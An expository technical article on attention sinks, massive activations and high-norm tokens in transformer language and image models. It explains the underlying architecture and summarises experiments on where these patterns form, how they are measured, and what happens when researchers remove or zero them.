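# Attention sinks, massive activations and high-norm tokens in transformers

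## How a transformer passes information between tokens

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image, by repeatedly mixing information between them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use a version of it.

Three patterns that nobody designed appear repeatedly in trained transformers. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the network's attention regardless of its content. A massive activation is a single number in a token's internal representation that is hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical. A high-norm token is one whose whole internal representation, taken as a vector, is unusually long; in image models, these are mostly patches of plain background. Su, Zhang and colleagues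 (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, reviewed more than 200 studies of sinks and found reports of them in language models, image models and models that combine the two. Researchers disagree about whether these patterns serve a function or merely result from how engineers build the network, and the disagreement depends on a few details of how transformers work.

### The residual stream

We can follow the word "sat" in the text "The cat sat on the mat" through Llama 2 7B, a language model whose trained weights Meta released publicly, supposing that each word is one token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's design step by step. The design is useful to know because later open models such as Qwen and Mistral follow it closely.

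The model begins with a look-up table that holds one vector of 4,096 numbers for each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The vector for "sat" is that token's embedding. The model has 32 layers, and each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, which makes 64 blocks in all. Every block computes a new vector and adds it to what is already there. If $h_i$ is the vector for "sat" before block $i$, and $F_i$ is the computation inside that block, then

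$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)).$$

The running sum $h$ is the token's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only by adding to it and reading from it. Whatever one block adds stays in the sum until a later block cancels it by adding the negative, so a very large number added at layer 2 is still present at layer 30 unless a block in between has cancelled it.

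### Normalization before each block

Blocks do not read the residual stream directly. They read a rescaled copy, which Llama models compute with a formula that Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed. For a vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates, coordinate $j$ of the copy is

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_j = \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k^2}}\; g_j,$$

where $g_j$ is a learned gain, fixed after training. The older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Zhang and Sennrich dropped that step, got comparable results on translation and other tasks, and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent depending on the model.

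Two properties of the formula matter later, and vectors of four coordinates with all gains set to 1 illustrate both. First, multiplying the whole input by a positive number leaves the output unchanged, so (10, 10, 10, 10) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both come out as (1, 1, 1, 1). Second, a very large coordinate shrinks to a moderate size and makes the others tiny. The vector (100, 1, 1, 1) comes out as roughly (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02), so the three coordinates that were 1 almost vanish from the normalized copy, although they are intact in the stream.

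Vaswani and colleagues normalized the running sum itself after each addition, an arrangement now called post-norm. Most current language models use pre-norm, in which each block reads a normalized copy of the sum and adds its output back unnormalized. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020), Xiong, Yang and colleagues proved, for a simplified network, that post-norm produces large gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights) near the output layer at the start of training, so training has to begin with very small steps. On a German-to-English translation task, their post-norm model scored about 34 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when training began with small steps, and 8.45 when it did not. Pre-norm models did not need this warm-up and reached comparable results in less time.

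The drawback of pre-norm is that it does not control the size of the residual stream. It rescales only the copy that each block reads, so the running sum can grow from block to block and is normalized only once, just before the model makes its prediction. Post-norm instead returns the sum itself to a standard size after every block.

### Queries, keys and values

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*). Every other part acts on each token separately.

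An attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B. Each head multiplies a token's normalized copy by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors, here of 128 numbers each: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, the head compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ that it may read, turns the results into attention weights, and adds up the value vectors in proportion to those weights:

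$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score, $\alpha_{ij}$ the attention weight, $o_i$ the result and $d_k$ the length of the keys. The middle formula is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from getting too large. If the coordinates of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push softmax into regions where gradients are tiny. Llama models also rotate queries and keys according to position before comparing them, so a score can reflect the distance between two tokens.

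A final learned matrix turns the combined results of all heads into a vector of 4,096 numbers, which the block adds to the residual stream of "sat". Programmers usually write this as one large multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues show that it is mathematically equivalent to each head adding its own vector. A head can therefore contribute a lot or almost nothing, independently of the other heads.

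In an attention head, queries and keys determine which tokens the head reads from, and values separately determine what it carries over. Attention weight alone is therefore a poor guide to a token's influence. A token with weight 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a token with weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 10 contributes one of length 1, about eleven times as long.

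### Why the weights cannot all be small

Suppose that a head has 100 tokens to read from and that all 100 scores equal the same number $s$. Each attention weight is then

$$\frac{e^{s}}{100\,e^{s}} = \frac{1}{100},$$

or 1 percent. The value of $s$ cancels out. The weights are 1 percent each if every token matches the query well ($s = 5$), and they are 1 percent each if none does ($s = -5$). Only differences between scores count. If one token scores 4.6 higher than the other 99, it takes half of the total, and a lead of 9.2 gives it 99 percent.

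An attention head that has learned to attend to, for example, the subject of a verb will often process text that contains nothing relevant. Even when all its scores are low, its attention weights still sum to 1. If they are spread evenly over 100 irrelevant tokens, the head adds the average of those tokens' value vectors to the residual stream. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) coined the term "attention sink" and proposed that sinks exist because the surplus weight has to go somewhere. Su and colleagues describe this as a widely discussed explanation.

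Softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, but this doesn't fully explain attention sinks. It constrains only the weights, so a head can still add almost nothing to the output if the weight lands on a token whose value vector is close to zero. The constraint alone also doesn't explain why the weight collects on one token rather than another.

### The feed-forward block

After the attention block comes the feed-forward block, which reads a freshly normalized copy $\tilde h$ of the stream for "sat" and no other token. In Llama models it computes

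$$F(\tilde h) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\tilde h)\odot(W_{\mathrm{up}}\tilde h)\big).$$

Two matrices expand the vector to three or four times its length. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones toward zero. The symbol $\odot$ denotes coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication of the two expanded vectors, and a third matrix brings the product back to 4,096 numbers. Because the block multiplies two projections of the same input, its output can grow with the square of the input's size along certain directions, which helps produce massive activations.

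That completes one layer. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for each of the 32,000 possible next tokens. A well-trained model should give "on" a high score at the position of "sat".

### The causal mask and the first token

During training, the model predicts the next token at every position at once, with the whole text as input. If "sat" could attend to "on", the model could copy the next token instead of predicting it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this "a leakage problem". The causal mask prevents it by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, later tokens get an attention weight of exactly zero. "The" can attend only to itself, "cat" to two tokens, "sat" to three, and "mat" to all six.

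The first token can therefore attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head of every layer, whatever the queries and keys are. Sun and colleagues note that, for this token, the attention block reduces to a fixed linear map, which multiplies the normalized copy of the token's vector by the same matrix in every text. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, similarly observe that the first token's vectors at every depth depend only on its embedding.

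Every later token can attend to the first token. Xiao and colleagues argue that this visibility makes the first tokens easier to train as sinks. The causal mask also favors early tokens without any training. In a text of 100 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of 1 from itself, 1/2 from the second token, 1/3 from the third and so on, an average of 5.2 percent. The last token receives 1 percent, and only from itself.

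Some transformers don't have this mask. BERT, an early language model that reads a passage in both directions, and standard image transformers let every token attend to every other. Su and colleagues report sinks in both, on separator tokens in BERT and on background patches in images. The first token's privileged position therefore cannot be the general reason that sinks form, though it may well explain where they form in models like Llama.

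Many language models place a special marker, the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, at the start of every text they process, so the first token is often not a word. During training, however, Gu and colleagues explain that engineers usually join documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of equal length, so a piece can begin with any token. Llama 2's developers inserted the marker before cutting, so, according to Xiao and colleagues, the first position held a mostly random token.

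Although the BOS token carries no information about the text, a model can come to depend on it heavily if training always places it first. Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters (adjustable weights) in several ways and measured their loss, the average prediction error, on text held back from training. A model that had always seen the BOS token in first position had a loss of 2.69 with the token and 7.56 without it. A model trained without a fixed BOS token had a loss of 2.69 with it and 2.70 without it.

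### Three meanings of "artifact"

Papers on sinks and massive activations often call them artifacts. The word can express three different claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

It can mean a measurement error, where a pattern comes from the method rather than the network. The 5.2 percent figure above could easily mislead in this way. A researcher who averaged attention over the text might conclude that the head is biased toward the first token, when it has no bias toward any token. The remedy is to test the method on a case where the answer is already known.

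"Artifact" can also mean a real pattern that depends on a design choice and would shrink or vanish if engineers chose differently. Sun and colleagues use the word this way when they call the joint appearance of sinks and massive activations "an architectural artifact". Supporting such a claim requires training a network with the choice changed and checking whether the pattern shrinks or vanishes.

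It can also mean a by-product with no function. The test for this is to remove the pattern from a trained network and check whether the output gets worse.

A trained transformer can rely on massive activations even if one with a different design would never have developed them. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the effect of setting four of them to zero at one layer of Llama 2 7B. Average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95 to 36.75 percent, and the model's ability to predict ordinary text collapsed. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. Replacing the four massive activations with their average values over many texts did no harm either, so the model needs these values to be large but does not use them to carry information about the particular text it is processing. Sun,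 Canziani and colleagues trained models with a different arrangement of normalization, which had far smaller extreme values and predicted text about equally well.

Authors switch between these meanings, sometimes within a sentence or two. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, call high-norm image tokens artifacts, then immediately say that the network has "repurposed" them "for internal computations". *What are you sinking?* (2025) treats sinks as reference points that help tokens' representations relate to one another. It also holds that the architecture limits how sinks emerge in training, so on its account they are both useful and dependent on design. Barbero and colleagues go further, reasoning that sinks must provide an important mechanism because they are widespread and arise as "a byproduct of gradient descent" (the standard training procedure)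 without anyone building them in. This inference seems too quick, because most of these networks share a design and a training method, and a shared design could produce the same useless by-product in all of them. Showing that sinks are useful requires experiments that intervene on them.

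## Attention sinks: definition, measurement and where they form

### Null attention and no-ops

Researchers noticed attention sinks four years before the term existed. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, ran sentences from Wikipedia through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. On average, 57 percent of the attention went to the first token of the sentence, and in some heads more than 97 percent did. Tokens seemed to attend there by default when the sentence contained nothing relevant. Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention" and excluded it from the rest of their analysis, which was about grammar.

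Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found a similar pattern in BERT, where the attention went to [SEP], a marker that ends each of the two passages in an input. If attention were spread evenly, two such tokens in 128 would get about 1/64 of it, but in layers 6 to 10 they got more than half. More than 90 percent of the attention from [SEP] went to itself and the other [SEP], so it is unlikely to be gathering a summary of the passage for other heads to read, which would require attending broadly over the passage. In one head, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to [SEP] serves as a no-op when a head's function does not apply. They also found that from layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, small changes in that attention have very little effect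 on BERT's loss.

A gradient only measures the effect of small changes, however, and removing a sink is a large change. A language model that generates text caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and in a long conversation this cache outgrows the available memory. A sliding window limits the cache to the most recent tokens, but this eventually removes the sink at the start of the text. Xiao and colleagues tested a window of 1,024 tokens with Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. The model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens among which it is undecided, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens together with the latest 1,020, it was 5.40.

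The softmax formula explains the collapse. If the first token has an attention weight of 0.9, all the others share 0.1, and dropping the first token multiplies each remaining weight by ten. A head that used to add almost nothing then adds a full-sized mixture of irrelevant value vectors.

The content of the first tokens hardly mattered. Perplexity was 5.60 with four line breaks in their place. The number of tokens kept mattered more. On another test, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 3,360 with no initial tokens, 11.88 with one, 9.59 with four and 9.54 with eight. Xiao and colleagues suspected that Llama 2 uses several tokens as sinks because it had no consistent first token in training. To test this, they trained a 160-million-parameter model with the same learnable token at the start of every sample, and it needed only that token as a sink, which supports their explanation. The effect of removing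 the first tokens also varies considerably between models. Falcon 7B's perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90.

### The sink rate

Xiao and colleagues identified sinks by looking at pictures of attention weights, which is impractical for a model with a thousand heads. Gu and colleagues replaced the pictures with a number. For head $h$ in layer $l$ and a text of $T$ tokens, they average the attention weight that token $k$ receives from itself and every later token, and then count the heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

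$$\bar\alpha_k^{\,l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T}\alpha_{ik}^{\,l,h}, \qquad \mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\big[\bar\alpha_k^{\,l,h} > \epsilon\big].$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Gu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.3 and $T$ to 64. They concede that there is no principled way to find the best threshold, so they chose one that was strict but not very sensitive to sequence length. With these settings, the first token's sink rate was 77 percent in GPT-2 XL, 92 percent in Llama 2 7B and 99 percent in Llama 3 8B.

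Text length affects the measure because a head that spreads its attention evenly still gives the first token the most attention on average, and its share is larger in short texts. In a text of 64 tokens, the first token gets an average of 7.4 percent, well below the threshold. In a text of nine tokens, it gets 31 percent and the head counts as having a sink, so the measure is close to meaningless on very short texts. On longer texts, Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate tends to fall as length increases, and that it falls faster when the threshold is strict.

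The choice of threshold can halve the measured sink rate. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a sink rate of 93.69 percent for Llama 3.1 8B at a threshold of 0.3. Barbero and colleagues report 45.97 percent for the same model at 0.8. The two studies used different texts, which may explain part of the gap. If the texts made no difference, nearly half of the model's heads would give the first token between 30 and 80 percent of their attention.

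Other measures are also in use. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that in GPT-2 Medium the first token receives 52 percent of all attention and is the most attended token for 76 percent of query-head pairs. Su and colleagues call a token a sink if the total attention it receives is more than $\tau$ times the average total, and they mention a value of 1,000 for $\tau$. Since every token's attention weights sum to 1, the average total is always 1, and no token can receive more than $T$, the number of tokens in the text. With $\tau$ set to 1,000, a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens cannot contain a sink, while in a text of 4,000 tokens a sink needs an average weight above 0.25. Figures from different papers are comparable only if the measure, threshold and text length are the same.

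### A short key that points the right way

A high score could come from a long key. The score of a query $q$ and a key $k$ depends on their lengths and on the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$q \cdot k = \lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\theta.$$

Gu and colleagues measured the lengths of queries and keys in Llama 3 8B separately from the angles between them. They found that the first token's key is much shorter than the average key but scores high because it points in nearly the same direction as most queries. As an invented example, suppose a query has length 10. An ordinary key of length 10 with a cosine of 0.1 to the query gives a dot product of 10, while a sink's key of length 4 with a cosine of 0.8 gives 32. After division by $\sqrt{128}$ and the softmax, the sink gets about seven times the attention weight of the ordinary token.

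One key can lie close to most queries only if the queries have a direction in common. In GPT-2, that direction comes from the query bias, a learned constant vector that each head adds to every query. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that the part of the key that comes from position is strongly aligned with this bias at the first position and points away from it at the others. When they set the bias to zero, the average attention weight on the first token fell from 0.563 to 0.251. Many other models have no query bias and still form sinks, so their queries must get a common direction in some other way.

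The first token's value vector also has a small norm, so a head that attends mostly to that token adds little to the residual stream. Gu and colleagues compare the sink to a bias on the keys, which takes up attention without contributing to the output. They trace the unusual direction of the first token's key to massive activations, which remain large after normalization while the token's other coordinates shrink.

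### What makes the first token special

Barbero and colleagues tested whether the first-token sink depends on the BOS token, using small models that they trained on 30 billion tokens each. During training, they varied whether documents began with a BOS token, whether one always came first in the model's input, and whether tokens could attend to earlier documents in the same input. They then measured the first token's sink rate with and without a BOS token in front of the text.

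| Training | Test text | Sink rate (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No BOS | BOS added | 65.10 | 2.69 |
| No BOS | no BOS | 65.15 | 2.70 |
| BOS always first | BOS added | 90.84 | 2.69 |
| BOS always first | no BOS | 0.05 | 7.56 |
| Attention within documents, no BOS | no BOS | 28.23 | 2.67 |
| Attention within documents, BOS before each | BOS added | 83.33 | 2.67 |
| Attention within documents, BOS before each | no BOS | 50.24 | 2.68 |
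| Attention within documents, BOS always first | BOS added | 90.56 | 2.67 |
| Attention within documents, BOS always first | no BOS | 0.00 | 7.78 |

Without a BOS token, an ordinary first token still becomes a sink in about 65 percent of heads. But if a model has always had a BOS token in first position, its sink forms only on that token.

The jump to 7.56 could have come from losing the sink or from the model never having seen a text without the BOS token, and the experiment does not separate the two. Peng and colleagues found that removing the BOS token from Mistral 7B cut its sink rate from 87.45 to 1.87 percent, yet the loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. A model can evidently lose nearly all of its first-token sink without collapsing, though these texts had at most 64 tokens and the result may not carry over to long ones.

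In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, Peng and colleagues found that removing the BOS token lowered the sink rate only from 93.69 to 89.40 percent, and left it practically unchanged from the third layer on. Within two layers, the model rebuilds the sink on whatever token comes first. A BOS token does seem to help models learn the sink faster. When Peng and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters, the sink rate after 20 billion tokens was 36 percent with a BOS token and 10 percent without. After 100 billion tokens the rates were nearly level, at 77 percent with the token and 80 percent without.

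The model must therefore have some way to recognize the first position. It can do this without positional encoding, which gives a transformer information about token order. Gu and colleagues trained small models with five kinds of encoding and one with none, and all six formed sinks. The model without encoding had a sink rate of 20 percent, compared with 18 percent for the model with rotary encoding, the kind Llama models use. Rotary encoding reflects only the distance between two tokens, so it does not mark any position as first. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) traces the information about absolute position to the causal mask. Under the mask, the softmax for the first token has one term and the softmax for the tenth sums over ten, so the mask alone makes positions differ. An experiment that let tokens attend in both directions isolated this effect.

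*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence for the causal mask's role in forming sinks. The first token can attend only to itself, so its value vector isn't averaged with any others. Every later token receives an average of several value vectors, which reduces variance. An equal-weight average of $n$ independent vectors, for example, has $1/n$ of their variance. When Li and colleagues blocked the token at index 10 in Llama 2 7B from attending to any earlier token, and left the mask unchanged for later tokens, that token became a new sink.

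In a second experiment they let the token attend normally but pushed its attention output further from the average output. With a large enough push, the token again became a sink. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not have this effect, so a longer vector is not enough. It has to differ sufficiently from the average, as the first token's does. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) finds the same difference in variance in networks with random weights, before any training. It proposes that training then makes the first token a sink because it already stands out, though this remains a hypothesis.

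Two results from Gu and colleagues fit this account well. If a text consists of one token repeated, averaging identical vectors changes nothing, so the first token should no longer stand out. Its sink rate does drop to zero on such texts in Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, but stays at 75 percent or more on sequences of random tokens. Gu and colleagues also trained models in which each token could attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens. The first token in a later token's window did not become a sink unless it was also the first token of the text, which is the only token that has never averaged over others.

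GPT-2 is an exception to this account. GPT-2 XL keeps a sink rate of 62 percent on repeated tokens. GPT-2 models add a different learned vector to the token at each position, which distinguishes the first token even when all the tokens are the same. When Ran-Milo and colleagues gave the first token of GPT-2 small the vector for the second position, the average attention weight on that token fell from 0.563 to 0.017. When they erased the token's own embedding instead, the weight was 0.561.

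The training data can also change where the sink forms. When Gu and colleagues put one fixed token in second or third place in every training text, the sink formed on that token instead of the first. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports the same for a fixed token near the start, but when that token is in about the sixteenth place or later, the sink forms on the first token again. Models seem to learn to place the sink on a token that they can reliably distinguish and that nearly all other tokens can attend to. The causal mask ensures that the first token always meets both conditions, which would explain why sinks form so regularly at the start even without a BOS token or a positional encoding.

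### Hard cases for the definition

Su and colleagues define a sink as a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention and carries little information of its own. They stress that "high attention alone does not suffice". The sink rate tests only for high attention, so it can also count tokens that receive it because they are relevant.

One head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B shows both kinds of attention. Barbero and colleagues found that it attends sharply to the preceding token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the BOS token otherwise. Both would appear as strong targets in a plot of the attention weights, but their value vectors differ. The BOS token's is the shortest and the apostrophe's the longest, so the head changes the residual stream substantially only in the apostrophe case. The sink rate also helps distinguish them because it averages attention over later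 tokens, and only one of those attends to the apostrophe. This helps less near the end of a text, where the average covers only a few weights and a single relevant link can push it above 0.3.

Delimiters such as periods and line breaks are harder to classify. Su and colleagues count them among the usual sinks of language models, as tokens with little meaning, though they do mark where one passage ends and the next begins. Zhang, Khan and Papyan, in *Attention Sinks* (2025), construct a small attention layer in which every token after a [SEP] attends almost only to it. The layer adds the [SEP]'s large value vector to all of those tokens, which tags them as belonging together. This shows that a token with little meaning of its own can have a useful function as a sink, but not how often trained models use delimiters this way. The evidence from BERT suggests that attending to them is a no-op.

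Papers also disagree about whether sinks hold information about the whole input. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* presents its results as support for the view that sinks act as stabilizers and carry no content. *BOS Summary* (2026), which studies models that combine images and text, cites an analysis that finds structured, global information in the sink. Under a causal mask, a BOS token in the first position cannot hold information about the particular input, because its vectors are the same for every input, but a sink at a later position could, because it has attended to the tokens before it.

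*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports such later sinks in long mathematical solutions written by language models. In DeepSeek-14B, they appeared at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530. These tokens look ordinary until layer 22, where a feed-forward block turns their vectors toward the BOS token's vector. Secondary sinks draw less attention than the BOS token and last for 2 to 22 layers. They appear at about the depth where the first token's own sink is weakest, which suggests that they compensate for it. Several families of Qwen models have them and CodeLlama does not, for reasons the paper leaves open. The usual sink rate, measured on the first token of a 64-token text, cannot detect these sinks. Even at the right position, it would understate a sink that lasts two layers, because the formula averages over all the model's layers.

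Sinks are harder to define in diffusion language models. These models start from a sequence of mask tokens, which are placeholders for unknown words, and replace them with words over many steps. At every step, each token can attend to every other. Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, studied three of these models and had to define a sink separately for each step, because many sinks move. In LLaDA-8B, a sink often stays in one place for several steps and then disappears, and sinks tend to form on punctuation, whitespace and mask tokens. Dream-7B, which its developers built from an ordinary left-to-right model, often has its sink on the rightmost mask token, and the sink shifts left as words replace the masks. In MMaDA-8B, most sinks stay in place.

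Whether a token is a sink can thus depend on the layer and the step, as well as on the token. Rulli and colleagues also tested how much the models rely on their sinks by blocking attention to the strongest one in every head. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 85 to 2 percent correct, while the diffusion models LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B fell from 76 to 75 percent and from 82 to 79 percent. Blocking ten sinks did more harm, lowering LLaDA-8B to 55 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to Llama, because Rulli and colleagues chose which tokens to block in the diffusion models from the previous step's attention weights, and so would have missed any sink that had since moved. Since many of these sinks stay in place for several steps, that probably explains only a small part of the difference.

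## Massive activations: how a few extreme values arise and attract attention

In most language models, the token that serves as a sink also has a few enormous values in its residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues examined a middle layer of Llama 2 7B while the model read short sentences. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values stood out. In one case, their magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. Sun, Chen and colleagues called such values massive activations and deliberately defined them loosely, as values whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in that layer's residual stream.

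Within a given model, massive activations always occur in the same few coordinates. In Llama 2 7B, they occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of 4,096, on the first token and on the first period or line break. Llama 2 13B has them only on the first token. Mixtral 8x7B also has them on other delimiters and on words such as "and" and "of".

Chance during training seems to determine which coordinates hold a model's massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three copies of the open model Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed. The sink token's three largest activations were at coordinates 357, 130 and 966 in one copy, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third.

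Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, which researchers described earlier. An outlier feature is a coordinate that is large for many tokens, while a massive activation is a single value at a single token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found ten outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none of these coordinates had massive activations.

### Thresholds and vector length

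The cutoff of 100 fails on small models, where a few coordinates of the sink token are still far larger than the rest but have lower values. McClendon and colleagues therefore use a ratio instead of a cutoff. They divide the largest magnitude in the sink token's vector by the median magnitude, find the layer where this ratio is highest, and call the largest coordinate there the massive activation.

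This method always finds a largest coordinate, even if the second largest is nearly as big. McClendon and colleagues therefore also sort the magnitudes and report the largest ratio between neighboring ones, which they call isolation. For example, the magnitudes 500, 480, 20 and 19 have an isolation of 24, because 480 is 24 times 20. In Pythia-410m, isolation rose from about 1 early in training to about 17 at the end. In a model of 51 million parameters that they trained for much less time, the magnitudes had no clear gap. The max-to-median ratio can also mislead when researchers compare stages of training. If the massive activation shrinks but the median shrinks faster, the ratio rises.

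Most of the recent large models tested still meet the original definition. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied a version that takes the median within the same token's vector. Of 24 models, 20 met it. Three of the other four were Qwen3.5 models, whose values are small overall. The fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had a coordinate of 7,968, but the median on that token was 13.9, so the ratio was only about 570.

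The last case shows why massive activations and high-norm tokens need separate definitions. Suppose one token's vector has one coordinate of 1,000 and 4,095 coordinates of 1, and another's has 4,096 coordinates of 15.66. Both vectors have a length of about 1,002, so both tokens are high-norm if typical lengths are much smaller, but only the first has a massive activation.

A massive activation usually makes its token high-norm. If the ordinary coordinates of a 4,096-dimensional vector follow a bell curve, the vector's norm is about 95 times the median coordinate magnitude. Raising a single coordinate to 1,000 times that median makes the norm more than ten times as large.

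### Sizes and numerical overflow

The largest values differ greatly between models of similar size. Chen and colleagues ran the same 5,000 texts through each model they tested and found peaks from the low hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to about 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than comparable ordinary models. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B peaked at 1,512 and the ordinary Qwen3-32B at 35,328. Longer training can also raise the peak. Ling-mini's grew from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

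Values this large can overflow float16, a common 16-bit number format that cannot represent anything above 65,504. Unsloth, which makes software for fine-tuning models, reported that activations in Gemma 3 models from 1B to 27B exceed this limit and become infinite. The next normalization then divides infinity by infinity, and the undefined result spreads through the rest of the network. The problem affects older graphics processors that support float16 but not bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a much wider range and lower precision. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues had to run all their Gemma 3 models in a 32-bit format for this reason.

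### Nearly constant values

Massive activations hardly depend on the text. Across 100 texts, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the largest in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. In Llama 2 13B, the largest varied by about 1 percent. Ordinary coordinates often vary by more than their average.

Sun, Chen and colleagues found that fixing massive activations at their average values does no harm to Llama 2 7B and 13B, but setting them to zero ruins the models. They concluded that massive activations act as biases, which are learned constants that a network adds regardless of the input. Owen and colleagues repeated the interventions on many more models. Fixing the values at their averages was again harmless, but the effect of setting them to zero varied widely. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia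 text.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would break when their massive activations were zeroed. In the vulnerable models, these activations tend to appear and vanish abruptly, though Gemma 7B does not fit this pattern. Some models may have been unharmed because the intervention did not fully remove the massive activations. It zeroed them only at the layer where they first appeared, and in Falcon 2 11B they grow in several steps, so later layers could have rebuilt them.

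### How blocks write, carry and cancel them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tracked the three largest coordinates block by block through each model. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations appear at block 4 of 64, the feed-forward block of the second layer. Before that, the tokens that will carry them have ordinary magnitudes. The values then stay almost constant until block 62, the feed-forward block of the second-to-last layer, which cancels them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

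The residual stream carries the values through the blocks in between, so those blocks do not need to maintain them. The blocks typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the same coordinates.

Other models show the same pattern. In Llama 2 13B, block 8 of 80 writes the extreme values, and blocks 78 and 79 cancel them. In Qwen3 14B, block 14 of 80 writes them and block 79 cancels them. Odd-numbered blocks are attention blocks, so feed-forward blocks do not always do the cancelling.

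The weights that produce massive activations are a tiny part of the model. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) traced massive activations in Llama 3 8B to the expanded vector inside the feed-forward block of the second layer. They selected the five rows of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and of $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ that produce the vector's five largest coordinates. These "massive weights" contain 40,960 numbers, about 0.0005 percent of the model's parameters. Setting them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.75 to 104.57 and lowered average accuracy on five tests from 73.0 to 39.4 percent.

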